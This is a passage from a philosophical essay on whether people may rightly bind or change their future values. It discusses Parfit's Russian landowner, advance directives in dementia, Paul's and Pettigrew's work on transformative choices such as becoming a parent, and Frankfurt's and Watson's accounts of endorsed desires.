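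The man favours his present ideals because he thinks they are correct. It matters that they are his present ones only because he has no other view to act on. He can't give the same reason for favouring his present tastes, since he doesn't think they are more correct than his later ones.

A variation on the Russian case shows how large this difference is. Suppose the young man loved cold showers and made his wife promise never to let him have hot water. Nobody would call her disloyal for heating it when he was 45. Similarly, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Erik, who can pay an extra £50 into his pension in return for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't then, in which case the £50 would be wasted.

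Now suppose the heir is a young reactionary who fears he will turn socialist in middle age and ties up the estate so that he can never give it away. He is as sure of his ideals as the socialist is, and Parfit's argument gives him the same reason to act on them. Anyone who would hold the socialist's wife to her promise but not the reactionary's is judging the ideals themselves, by a standard that doesn't depend on either man's values.

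Pettigrew's Fernando is harder to judge. If he opts in now, his pension scheme will donate 10 per cent of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires, and he can't reverse the decision. He wants to opt in, but he knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. Looking after one's children is also an ideal, or close to one, so he can't dismiss his later wish as a mere taste. To justify binding himself, he has to believe that the wish will be a mistake.

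The young Russian needs the same belief. If he expected to give up socialism because he would learn that peasants who received land usually lost it to moneylenders, he would have little reason to dread the change. Parfit points out that someone who predicts a particular change of mind and thinks it will be for the better has in effect already changed his mind. The Russian dreads his change because he expects it to be a corruption. Such corruption does happen, and Parfit mentions poets who make worse and worse selections for successive editions of their selected poems. But the young man might wonder whether it is arrogant to think himself wiser at 25 than at 45. Parfit takes this doubt seriously and doesn't resolve it. He says that anyone who acts on it should also give weight to the values of everyone else who is as likely to be right, and that it may be absurd to tell people not to value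 more what they value more.

### Instructions for a time of dementia

The landowner can at least argue with his wife, but someone with advanced dementia may be unable to argue with the instructions she left when she was well. According to *Steering clear of Akrasia* (2023), a review in the journal *Bioethics*, many jurisdictions let patients sign directives that give up their power to object if they later lose the capacity to make decisions. These are sometimes called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely.

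Pettigrew (2023), in *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, describes a vegetarian who wants to remain one even if she develops dementia and stops caring about vegetarianism. Suppose this happens, and she asks for the sausages she sees other residents eating. Her carers have to decide whether to follow her earlier wishes or her current ones, and they can't settle this by consulting their own present values. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, compares the main answers to this kind of question, treating it as one about what is good for the patient.

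The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would give priority to what she valued when she was well. He distinguished experiential interests, such as having pleasant experiences, from critical interests in what makes a life genuinely better, such as achievements, relationships and living up to worthy ideals. Her own convictions help to determine her critical interests, and living by them also has value. Dworkin goes by her present convictions as long as she has a view of her life as a whole. Once she has lost that view, he goes by her earlier convictions, and by those she shouldn't have the sausages. Franklin-Hall objects that Dworkin apparently ranks critical interests above experiential ones in every case, which is implausible when doing so would mean intense and prolonged pain.

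If the vegetarian had deliberately given up her principles at 50, while she could still judge her life as a whole, Dworkin would go by her new convictions. Her old ones might condemn the change, but they would no longer determine what was good for her. If she had instead deliberately made herself permanently blissful and unable to form any view of her life, her earlier convictions would be the last she had, and on Dworkin's view they would still apply.

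Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, thinks that a patient's interests depend on her present physical and mental capacities. She considers it nonsense to say that dignity, privacy and bodily integrity affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients, even though they matter to most competent people. On this view, if the vegetarian can no longer care about animals, her past concern for them has no bearing on her interests, and she should probably have the sausages if she enjoys them. The same reasoning would apply if a person's value were removed on purpose. She might object beforehand, but once she could no longer care, nobody could say on her behalf that the loss was still bad for her. This is hard to accept, because it would let someone get rid of an interest by destroying the capacity it depends on.

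Franklin-Hall makes a related point with a story about Jay, an alcoholic who abandoned his family and later wrote to his daughter to apologise. Above all, he wants her to forgive him. She leaves a message saying that she does, but he is so ill when he hears it that it only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. If only his reactions at the time count, her forgiveness did him no good. Franklin-Hall thinks we should go by the more stable attitudes that his illness was hiding. A defender of present attitudes could agree, provided that Jay still had those attitudes while he was ill. Franklin-Hall thinks it is then only a short step to counting values that a dementia patient never gave up but can no longer express.

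The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska agrees with Dworkin that earlier values can matter, but she would turn to them much later in the illness. In 1999 she argued that a patient can value things without a view of her life as a whole, as long as she can give some account of why they are worthwhile and recognise that she could be wrong. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can do this, and Jaworska would treat them like anyone else whose values have changed. She later required only a capacity to care, meaning a lasting pattern of emotional involvement with something. If the vegetarian still cares about her friends at the home, her present wishes would decide what she eats, whatever her old principles were. A person who changes her values on purpose almost always remains able to value things, so on this view we should follow her new values. The result would be the same if someone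 else had changed her values, because the test concerns what she can still do.

Franklin-Hall argues that this test is the wrong one to use. He imagines Ms. Henderson, who always gave part of her income to her church and meant to do so for life, but no longer understands why. On Jaworska's view, that commitment has no bearing on her interests while she cares about anything else, even if continuing to give would interfere with nothing she now enjoys. It would matter again if her illness got so bad that she cared about nothing. Franklin-Hall finds it strange that a value should stop mattering and then start again.

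### Ms. Bell's heirlooms

Franklin-Hall prefers to ask about each value separately. In his example, Ms. Bell has fairly advanced dementia but still lives at home with the help of aides. Her daughter Claire notices that some family heirlooms are missing and suspects the aides, then discovers that her mother has been giving the heirlooms to neighbours and friends, with real joy. Ms. Bell used to care a lot about keeping these things in the family. When Claire reminds her of this, Ms. Bell makes a joke and changes the subject.

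Franklin-Hall asks whether Ms. Bell is answerable for no longer caring about the heirlooms, meaning that it would make sense to ask her why she changed her mind. She is answerable if she can still understand and appreciate why they used to matter to her. In that case she has revised her values, and the new ones count. If she has lost that understanding to the disease, she hasn't revised her values, and keeping the heirlooms in the family is still in her interest, as is the pleasure of giving them away. To weigh these two interests, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining Ms. Bell before the illness, watching her present self with sympathy and knowing that she is about to take her place. She might well ask Claire to put the most precious pieces somewhere safe and let her go on giving away the rest.

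Pettigrew is more reluctant to give earlier values priority. He pictures a person as a group of selves spread out over time, none more real than the others. He would give past selves a say in some cases, such as when they made sacrifices to build up an estate, but he doubts that the vegetarian's past sacrifices oblige her later self in the same way. Dementia makes people's beliefs about consequences less reliable, but he sees less reason to think that it makes their desires less legitimate. For twenty years he has helped to run a club for adults with cognitive disabilities, where, in his experience, carers help people to get what they want and are rarely tempted to replace their aims. People whose disabilities are lifelong, though, have no earlier, unimpaired self to be compared with.

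This is a fair warning against treating Ms. Bell as a lesser version of herself. Franklin-Hall can accept most of it, because he counts her present wishes too. They still disagree about whether a value she never rejected still counts. The comparison with Pettigrew's club doesn't settle that, since people with lifelong disabilities have no earlier values of this kind to lose.

Franklin-Hall's test favours the Russian landowner. He never decided to stop being a socialist, but someone who lets his ideals fade while he is busy with other things is still answerable for losing them if he could have thought about them as they faded. The landowner can explain why he used to be a socialist and why he isn't one now. In an earlier article, *Binding the Self* (2023), Franklin-Hall argued that people have authority to make a Ulysses contract only if their wishes when they sign it express the values they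 will still hold later better than their later wishes do. By that standard, the young man had no authority to bind his older self. The peasants may still have had a right to the land, but that is a separate question.

The same test applies to deliberate changes. If Marta succeeds in caring less about professional rankings, she will still remember what she saw in them, so her old ambition will no longer help determine what is good for her. But an intentional act doesn't always have this effect. Franklin-Hall says that someone who suffers brain damage in a reckless accident bears some responsibility for the injury, but isn't answerable for the convictions it took away. Suppose that Ms. Bell, while she was well, had chosen a treatment for severe pain, knowing that it would leave her unable to see why the heirlooms mattered. She would have accepted that loss without deciding that the heirlooms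 were unimportant, so her interest in them should survive the treatment. If she had instead chosen it because she had come to think her attachment to the heirlooms was petty and wanted to be rid of it, she would already have made up her mind about them.

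## Becoming a parent

Someone who decides to have a child will probably come to care about different things, and will then judge the decision by values it produced. Pettigrew spent over ten years wondering whether to adopt. He valued time with his friends and knew that a child would leave him less of it. But he had watched friends become parents and start to value time with their children more than time with their friends, without liking their friends any less. So life with a child looked like a sacrifice by his present values, but it might suit his later ones very well.

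Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, argued that ordinary decision theory works for middle-sized choices, much as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects. It doesn't help with very small choices. For example, a shopper facing identical boxes of corn flakes just picks one (Oxford University Press blog, 2021). It also works poorly for very big choices, including a kind that Ullmann-Margalit called opting. Someone who opts knows that the choice will transform her and that she can't take it back, and the life she turned down continues to affect the one she chose.

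Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. Before the choice, he did not want the preferences he would acquire, but once he had them, he approved of having them. She asks whether he chose rightly, and then who is asking that question, who is answering it, and on whose behalf.

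Suppose he had refused to become a father. A friend might have told him that he would love it, but that prospect was part of what put him off, because he didn't want to be a man who would be content with such a life. Gandhi has the same reason to ignore the promise that he will enjoy killing. The strength of the reluctant father's reason depends on whether his objection to being boring is a taste, like a dislike of talking about schools and bedtimes, or an ideal, like the young Russian's socialism.

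### Why the two standards disagree

Suppose Ines rates a life without children at 7 and a life as a parent at 4, taking into account everything she now cares about. If she has a child, she will come to rate parenthood at 9 and will still rate childlessness at 7. If she doesn't, her ratings won't change.

| Whose ratings | Life without children | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Ines now | 7 | 4 |
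| Ines later, if she remains childless | 7 | 4 |
| Ines later, if she has a child | 7 | 9 |

Having a child would be a change for the worse for Ines by the current-values standard, but a change for the better by the values she would have as a parent. Neither verdict involves a mistake about the facts, because she could expect the same broken nights and the same first day at school with either set of values and still rate the life differently.

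Another problem with the later-values standard is that Ines will approve of her choice whether she has a child or remains childless. The philosophers Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call decisions like this self-reinforcing. To use the standard before deciding, Ines has to compare ratings from two different versions of herself, the 9 she would give parenthood as a parent and the 7 she would give childlessness as a childless woman.

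### What a prospective parent can't know

Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that Ines has no way of arriving at the 9. People usually advise someone like her to imagine what it would be like for her to have a child and to remain childless, then choose whichever she expects to value more. Paul thinks this can't be a rational way to choose, whether or not Ines ends up with a child.

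Paul's argument starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every scientific fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that while Mary is still in the room, she can't tell whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly, so she can't put a value on the experience.

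Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. An experience is personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Tasting durian for the first time teaches people what it tastes like but leaves them much as they were. Paul thinks having a first child is transformative in both ways for most people. Ines can't know beforehand what having a child will be like or what she will want afterwards.

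The argument applies only to people who choose by imagining how their future will feel. A queen who has a child because the throne needs an heir can choose rationally without imagining that. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, Paul also offers a way to choose for people without such a reason. Ines can ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. If she values that discovery for its own sake, she can rationally have the child, which Paul calls choosing revelation. She can also rationally decline if she prefers not to find out.

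Curiosity seems a weak reason for creating a person. *Choosing to be changed*, a paper on Paul's proposal, argues that someone in this position should rely mainly on who she already is. It describes Julia, a doctor from a small English town who is considering a post in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't know what the work will be like or how it will change her, but she knows that she values being a doctor and helping people in need. This gives her a reason to go that she can explain to anyone her decision affects. The paper's proposal amounts to the current-values standard, restricted to values that a person endorses on reflection. It works well for Julia, whose commitments favour going to Syria, but it gives Ines little reason to have a child unless her commitments include something like founding a family.

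Other critics think that Paul exaggerates how little people know about parenthood before they have a child. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, points out that many people have helped to bring up younger siblings, nieces or nephews, that parents decide about second and third children from experience, and that anyone can learn from how other people's lives have gone. Looking after a nephew probably teaches someone more about the work than about loving a child of her own, and what parents learn from their first child comes too late to help them decide whether to have that child. The point about learning from other people's lives is harder to answer.

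Pettigrew turns that appeal into a calculation. Decision theory deals with uncertainty, so Ines can treat her future values as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose that, after talking to many parents, she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she would later rate parenthood at 12 and a 40 per cent chance that she would rate it at 4.5. Her expected later rating is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 9. Paul wants people to grasp imaginatively what a future would be like for them, and a figure worked out from other people's reports doesn't provide that. But this objection is about how Ines would be choosing, and it doesn't show that the figure is worthless.

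People may also underestimate how much they will change. The psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported evidence of this in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), a set of studies with more than 19,000 participants aged 18 to 68. They asked some participants how much their personality, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. People of a given age predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. In another study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years earlier.

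The comparison is between one group's predictions and another group's memories, and people may remember more change than there was. For personality, the researchers could check this against a survey that had measured the same Americans about ten years apart, and the remembered changes were about as large as the measured ones. They had no such check for values. The gap could also arise without anyone predicting badly. Someone who is certain to become either two points more adventurous or two points less, with equal chances of each, can sensibly predict that she will stay about where she is. When she looks back, she knows which way she moved and reports a change of two points. The studies also concerned the ordinary passing of a decade, whereas a prospective parent has usually heard from everyone she knows that a child will change her.

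### Averaging over selves

If Ines can estimate her later values, she still has to decide how much they should count. Pettigrew thinks she should decide on behalf of all her selves, past, present and future, by averaging their ratings and giving each self a weight. She should average only the ratings. For beliefs about what will happen, she should use her present ones, because sensible beliefs already take account of whatever she knows about the evidence her other selves have. Agnes Callard, a philosopher who writes about how people come to value new things, thinks that dividing up a life in this way misdescribes that process.

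Leave out her past selves, and let w be the weight she gives to her later self, with 1 − w for her present one. Then:

Value of parenthood = (1 − w) × 4 + w × 9 = 4 + 5w

Value of childlessness = (1 − w) × 7 + w × 7 = 7

Parenthood scores higher than childlessness when 4 + 5w is greater than 7, that is, when w is greater than 0.6. If Ines gives both selves equal weight, parenthood scores 6.5 and she should remain childless. At a weight of 0.7, it scores 7.5 and she should have the child.

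In Pettigrew's own example, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. At present she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. But she knows of research in which police training made recruits value conformity more, and she expects the same to happen to her. She now rates conservation at 5 and police work at 3, but as a police officer she would rate police work at 10. If she ignores her past selves, she should join the police whenever she gives her later self a weight above 2/7, or about 0.29. This threshold is lower than Ines's because Aneri is less reluctant now and would be more enthusiastic later.

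Suppose Ines settles on 0.7 and has the child. She has then deliberately chosen a life she rates at 4 over one she rates at 7, without weakness of will or any mistake about the facts. This looks like a counterexample to the claim that nobody can deliberately choose a change that is bad by her current values. A defender of the claim will say that Ines must care about treating her later self fairly, and that her rating of 4 leaves this out. If she does care, her real present rating of parenthood is above 7, and her choice is not a counterexample.

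Pettigrew, however, compares the weight to a moral duty to other people affected by one's decision, and doesn't make it depend on what Ines cares about. People can recognise a duty without wanting what it requires, so the dispute depends on whether a duty that Ines accepts reluctantly is one of her current values. If it is, the claim means little more than that she chose for reasons she accepted, and she could still dislike almost everything about the result.

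Averaging, like the expected-utility rule, doesn't distinguish between someone who has a child partly in the hope of becoming less selfish and someone who merely foresees the change.

### Two selves on one scale

The average makes sense only if a 9 from the later Ines means the same as a 9 from the present one. The usual way to put numbers on someone's preferences is to find out what risks she would take. The method assigns 10 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. If she is indifferent between a third outcome for certain and a 75 per cent chance of the best outcome with a 25 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome gets 7.5. But the choice of 10 and 0 is arbitrary, and 100 and −100 would represent her preferences just as well. The method therefore gives each Ines her own scale but doesn't show whether a 9 on one equals a 9 on the other.

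A fixed group of people choosing together would only need to match the units of their scales, because adding 3 to every number on one member's scale raises all the options equally and can't change the result. But the self who rates parenthood at 9 will exist only if Ines has the child. Subtracting 3 from every number on that self's scale lowers the 9 to 6 and changes nothing on the childless side. Parenthood is then worth 4 + 2w, which can't reach 7 whatever the weight. Ines therefore needs to fix the zero of the later scale as well as its unit, or either option could come out ahead.

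Pettigrew looks at several ways to do this. One is to give every self 0 for the worst thing she can imagine and 1 for the best. But then a lemon ice cream would count as worth more to a man each time he imagined a worse torture. Another approach, from the economist John Harsanyi, is to imagine being each person and ask which you would rather be. That requires Ines to imagine being a parent, which Paul says she can't do.

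Pettigrew prefers to compare differences. After having the child, Ines could judge that the value she places on parenthood had risen by more than the earlier gap between parenthood and childlessness. In the example, it rose by 5 and the gap was 3. If she can find two cases in which such differences match exactly, they determine the whole later scale. It is reasonable to ask this of a parent who remembers her old life, but Ines has to make the comparison before she has the child. The best she can do is ask parents who were once as reluctant as she is how much their feelings changed.

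Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, objects to using gambles at all. The method assumes that a chance matters only because of the outcome it might bring. Mountaineers don't treat risk this way, because a climb without danger would be different and, to them, worth less. Randell thinks many life-changing choices are similar. A teacher can take pride in having kept faith with her students partly because she might have lost it. If that is right, an outcome reached through real danger can be worth more than the same outcome with a guarantee, and the method will get its value wrong. This is persuasive for climbing and has some force for teaching, but it seems weaker for parenthood, where most people would gladly do without the risk of regret.

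### Choosing the weights

Ines's case depends entirely on whether w is above 0.6, and Pettigrew's theory doesn't specify what w should be. Burri (2022), in a *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, complains that the strictly rational part of the theory requires only that the weights add up to one. Ines can therefore usually find weights that would have led to whatever she decides.

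Pettigrew objects to always giving all of a person's selves equal weight. In his example, someone in an oppressive society can either work to improve it or teach herself to like it. Suppose her past, present and future selves would all value the improved society at 6, but her past and present selves value the oppressive one at 2. If she could bring her future self to value the oppressive society above 14, its average value would exceed (2 + 2 + 14)/3 = 6, so under equal weights she should learn to love the oppression. Pettigrew finds this monstrous. He suggests that people may give no weight to selves with impermissible values, and that it is often reasonable to give more weight to selves whose values are close to their present ones.

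The second suggestion also protects against fanatics. If the later Ines rated parenthood at U, parenthood would win whenever w was greater than 3/(U − 4). If U were 34, any weight above 0.1 would be enough. With fixed weights, a later self could therefore decide the outcome just by wanting something intensely enough. A weight that shrinks fast enough as the values move apart prevents this.

But weighting by closeness favours the values of whoever is choosing, whether those values are good or bad. Burri shows this by reversing the case of Fernando's pension. The published book's version of that case has portraits of Fernando and his pets in place of his children. Burri's Fernanda wants the portraits now and knows that she will later prefer the charity. If she weights her values by closeness, she should lock in the portraits. Burri thinks that she could reasonably give her later values more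 weight because they are morally better. The theory can accommodate that, but then the moral judgement determines the result and the averaging only reflects it.

The same trouble arises when someone risks becoming a person she now condemns. Randell imagines a new teacher considering a job at a school where her colleagues would be people who have given up on the students. If she takes the job, she may come to value her colleagues' acceptance more than teaching well. Averaging would count those later values in judging whether she should have taken the job, and even a small weight may be more than she now thinks they deserve. She could set the weight at zero, as Pettigrew allows for impermissible values. But the reluctant father might want to do the same to the values of the boring father he would become, even though those values are permissible. If people may exclude any later self they disapprove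 of, the average reduces to the current-values standard.

Pettigrew also accepts that the advice from his rule can depend on how finely someone describes her options. His example is a decision about adopting a child called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. The parent's preference between the two keeps changing as evidence comes in. When the option is described simply as "adopting Sophie", it scores 2, and not adopting scores 1. In Pettigrew's more detailed calculation, which separates the two personalities, adopting scores 0. But that calculation mistakenly allows a substantial chance that Sophie is an introvert even where the evidence has made the parent certain that she is an extrovert. With probabilities that match the parent's beliefs, the detailed calculation also gives adopting a score of 2.

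A similar instability does appear once the weights depend on closeness. Suppose Ines now rates parenthood at 4 and has an even chance of keeping that rating or coming to rate it at 14. She gives a weight of 0.65 to a self whose rating is 5 points from her own and 0.3 to one whose rating is 10 points away. If she lumps the possibilities together, she expects a later rating of 9, and parenthood scores 4 + 0.65 × 5 = 7.25, which beats 7. If she considers them separately, it scores 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 7 in one case and 4 in the other, an average of 5.5, which is less than 7. Pettigrew's remedy is to use a description detailed enough to include everything that any of her selves would ever care about. That settles which sum is right, but giving such a description is hard for someone who doesn't yet know what she will care about.

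### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often encourage a hesitant friend by telling her she'll be glad afterwards. This reasoning seems sound when she is deciding whether to go for a run. In a 2009 article, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman asked why it goes so badly wrong elsewhere, and Pettigrew discusses a case like hers.

Deborah wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about the age of forty. If she waits three months, the virus will be gone and there will be no such risk. She strongly prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will love the child she has and won't wish she had had a different one. So she can truthfully say that if she becomes pregnant now, she'll be glad she did. Almost everyone would still tell her to wait.

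Harman argues that a mother's love makes it reasonable for her to prefer the life that contains her actual child, but does not make it true that she chose well. Before conception, there is no child for her to love. Deborah's later gladness can therefore be sincere without giving her a reason to conceive now.

Pettigrew explains the case by taking a weighted average of Deborah's present and later values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she now rates having the child with the illness at 3 and the child without it at 8, and that she will later rate whichever child she has at 9. Her later ratings are the same either way, so her present preference decides the matter. Waiting has the higher average whenever her later values get a weight below 1. At a weight of exactly 1 the options tie, so someone who counted only later values would have no objection to conceiving now.

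This gives the right answer, but perhaps for the wrong reason. If caring for a child with a terrible prognosis made Deborah's bond slightly stronger, so that she rated that life at 10, conceiving now would count as the better choice once her later self's weight passed 5/6. It is hard to believe that a stronger bond could make the choice better. Harman's explanation doesn't have this consequence, because it doesn't depend on how strong the attachment is. The choice also seems wrong more because of the child's illness than because of Deborah's satisfaction, though it is notoriously hard to say whom she would be wronging, since the child would otherwise never exist.

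Pettigrew goes further than Harman and rejects the reasoning even in the case of the run. Being glad means rating what one did above what one might have done, by the values one has afterwards. He thinks people should instead rate each option by the values they would have after choosing it, and compare those ratings. In his example, a restaurant offers two menus. With the first, the diner takes a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and he is then served the sorbet. With the second, he takes a pill that makes him hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and he is then served the ice cream. If he chooses the second menu, he will be glad he didn't get the sorbet. But he should plainly choose the first, although he will wish he had ice cream while he eats the sorbet.

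The philosopher Krister Bykvist had made a similar comparison in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), the work that Pettigrew considers closest to his own. Bykvist's example is someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer to be single, and that if she stays single she will prefer to be married. She will disapprove of whichever choice she makes, so she can't decide by asking which one she'll be glad of. Bykvist argues that she should compare how she would feel about each life while living it, and ignore how she would feel about the life she isn't leading. On his view, if she would rate marriage at 6 as a wife and single life at 4 as a single woman, she should marry, even if as a wife she would rate single life at 7.

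On Bykvist's view, Ines should have the child, because 9 is higher than 7. Her present reluctance doesn't count, because it is an opinion about a life she isn't yet leading. Pettigrew would count it. Bykvist's view is attractive as an account of what will be good for Ines, since she will have to live the life. It is less attractive when her later contentment comes from values she has good reason to reject. Bykvist was also writing about prudence, which doesn't settle what else she has reason to care about.

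### Policies that produce their own supporters

Governments influence big decisions too. Ullmann-Margalit noted that incentives and institutions could encourage people to choose one way, for example to work in legal aid rather than corporate law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler had defended policies that steer people without forcing them, provided they make people better off "as judged by themselves". This condition works well when a person's values don't change. A worker whose employer enrols her in a pension scheme by default probably wanted to save beforehand and is pleased afterwards that she did.

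Paul and Sunstein argue in *As Judged By Themselves* (2019) that the proviso gives no clear answer when a policy changes the preferences people judge it by. Suppose a government persuades many people like Ines to have children. Beforehand they would have judged themselves worse off as parents, but afterwards they judge themselves better off. If the government had campaigned for small families instead, the same people would have stayed childless and approved of that. A survey after either campaign would find the public satisfied, so the government can't use the survey to show that it picked the right campaign.

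A government could ask people before the campaign, but then their existing values could block changes that some of them would have had good reason to welcome. Averaging would require officials to choose the weights for everyone, even though two people with the same ratings might reasonably choose differently. This is a good argument for helping people find out what parenthood is like and leaving the decision to them. But the problem would remain, because schools, taxes and housing costs affect how many people have children even when nobody designs them to.

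## The drug addict and the desires he endorses

Ines gives her two ratings of parenthood at different times, but a person can also have conflicting desires at a single moment. An addict may crave a drug and hate the craving. If he enters treatment to get rid of the craving, he acts against one of his strongest desires. Whether the treatment is bad by his current values depends on which of his desires count as his values.

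Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguishes first-order from second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. When someone wants a particular desire to move him to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, in order to understand his patients better, without wanting the craving to make him take it.

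Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same physical addiction, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take it and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. He fights the craving and always loses. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and if the craving began to fade, he would do whatever he could to revive it. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him. He may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to want it.

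### How endorsement repairs the claim

Suppose the unwilling addict signs up for a month of injections that would permanently remove his craving. If his current values include everything he desires, he has deliberately made a change that is bad by one of them, and a powerful one. Frankfurt's distinction gives a defender of the claim a reason to discount the craving. The addict endorses his desire to abstain and disowns his desire for the drug, so the treatment is a clear improvement by the desires he endorses.

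The same distinction shows the error in the original claim. On the tenth day, with the craving at its worst, the addict buys a second drug that cancels the injections and will leave the craving stronger than before. He knows what it does and takes it on purpose. He does this because of a desire he disowns, and the result is bad by the desires he endorses. So the claim needs a condition: a deliberate change isn't bad by a person's endorsed desires if those desires lead him to make it.

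The verdicts are reversed for the willing addict. The injections would be bad by the desires he endorses, and a drug that kept his craving strong would be good. The wanton endorses none of his desires, so there is no verdict for him, and we can only say which desire is stronger.

The repair creates a problem because "current values" no longer means one thing. The injections are bad by the craving and good by the wish to be free of it. Endorsed desires can also conflict with one another, as Marta's do if she is proud of her professional ambition and wants to keep it. Adding up her gains and losses doesn't help if she hasn't settled how much weight each desire should have. Frankfurt accepts that a person with an unresolved conflict among his second-order desires may have no second-order volition. He thinks that in severe cases this paralyses the person or leaves him a bystander to his own behaviour.

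### Watson's objection and the regress

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a desire about desires should have any special authority, since it is just one more desire in the conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that the unwilling addict's craving has a strength of 10, his desire to abstain has a strength of 5, and his second-order desire that the craving should lose has a strength of 3. If strength decides, the craving wins by 10 to 8. Frankfurt needs the second-order desire to settle the conflict anyway, and Watson sees no reason why being about other desires would let it do so. Someone could have a second-order desire and not care whether it prevailed, which would make him a wanton one level up. Adding a third-order desire to support the second raises the same question about the third, and so on without end.

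Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, asks a related question: if a person's first-order and second-order desires conflict, why should he change the first-order ones to match the second-order ones and not the reverse? *It's Easy Being Free*, a paper on Frankfurt's theory, imagines an agent who could, with enough therapy, change the desires she acts on to match the ones she wants to act on. A different therapist could bring the two into agreement by persuading her to stop minding which desires she acts on. Pettigrew adds that second-order preferences tend to change along with first-order ones. He now prefers to have the preferences of someone without children, but if he adopted a child he would prefer to have a father's, so asking which preferences he would rather have doesn't settle whether to adopt.

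Frankfurt anticipated the regress in the 1971 essay and replied that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one of his desires. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work can say that no further question arises about whether he wants to want this. Watson found the reply arbitrary if it means only that the man refuses to go any higher. If the commitment itself ends the regress, a person could just as well commit himself to a course of action, and the orders of desire would be unnecessary.

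Frankfurt gave a fuller answer in a 1987 essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*. He compared a person examining his desires to someone checking a sum. She could keep checking her checks, but once she has no doubt about the answer she can reasonably stop, because she expects any further check to agree. Similarly, someone who finds no unresolved conflict in what he wants can stop questioning it, and Frankfurt calls such a person wholehearted. In 1992 he explained that wholeheartedness doesn't require a further desire or act of approval. The person is satisfied with his desires, meaning he understands his own state of mind and has no inclination to change it.

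This stops the regress, because the absence of an inclination needs no further endorsement. But it may not give a desire authority, since a person may have no inclination to change because he is exhausted or depressed. The comparison with arithmetic also assumes that there is a right answer, which may not exist for desires. It makes sense to stop checking a sum because independent checks tend to find the right answer. If there is nothing for desires to be right about, someone's confidence that further reflection would agree with him is only a prediction about himself.

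Wholeheartedness also narrows the claim about deliberate change. If the unwilling addict wholeheartedly wants to be rid of his craving, no desire he endorses opposes his treatment. Marta, however, is still proud of her ambition, and by the time she can give it up wholeheartedly, she will already have made much of the change she is trying to make.

### Watson's alternative

Watson distinguishes valuing from desiring. To value something is to judge it good, and a person's values are the ends and principles he would give, when calm and not deceiving himself, as his view of a good and defensible life. A person can desire something without judging it good at all. For example, a mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, yet see no good in doing it, rather than some good that other considerations outweigh.

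On this view, a person loses something when a desire is removed only if he values what the desire was for. Watson compares a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil with one who chooses celibacy because he expects it to be the most fulfilling life for him. Only the second believes he is giving anything up. If both took a pill that ended all sexual desire, the change would set back one of the second man's values and none of the first man's. People also value some appetites in their own right. Most of us would feel we had lost something if we lived on tasteless capsules and were never hungry again, because we value wanting food as well as eating it.

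Watson's account explains better than Frankfurt's why the craving is easy to discount. The unwilling addict sees nothing good in the drug, or not enough. The account fits deliberate changes of value less neatly, because Watson says that people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires they want to act on. Someone who sets out to change her values is asking about herself. But her answer may still rest on a judgement about the world. If Marta wants to care about her neighbour because the neighbour's welfare matters, Watson can say that she already values that welfare and wants her feelings to match.

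Separating values from desires is harder than these cases suggest. Watson notes that a strong desire can affect a person's judgement, so that he thinks its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts. Someone's upbringing may also leave him with a feeling that divorce is wicked, which he cannot shake even though he sees no justification for staying married. The feeling sounds like a value when he puts it into words, but Watson classes it with the appetites.

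Watson gives a person's values authority because nobody can step back from all of them at once. A person can reject one of his principles only by relying on others, and if he rejected them all he would have no point of view from which to choose. This argument supports the authority of the whole set, but not of any particular value. Watson also accepts that a person may have conflicts he can't resolve, so even after discounting every mere craving, he may still not reach a single verdict on a change of values.

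### A moral sense that examines itself

If people can examine values only by using other values, perhaps they should ask whether a set of values holds up when judged by its own standards. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard found such a test in David Hume. Hume thought that we call a trait a virtue because we feel approval when we consider, from a general point of view, how it affects its possessor and the people around him. This moral sense depends on sympathy. When we consider sympathy itself from the same point of view, we approve of it too, so our moral sense leads us to approve of its own source.

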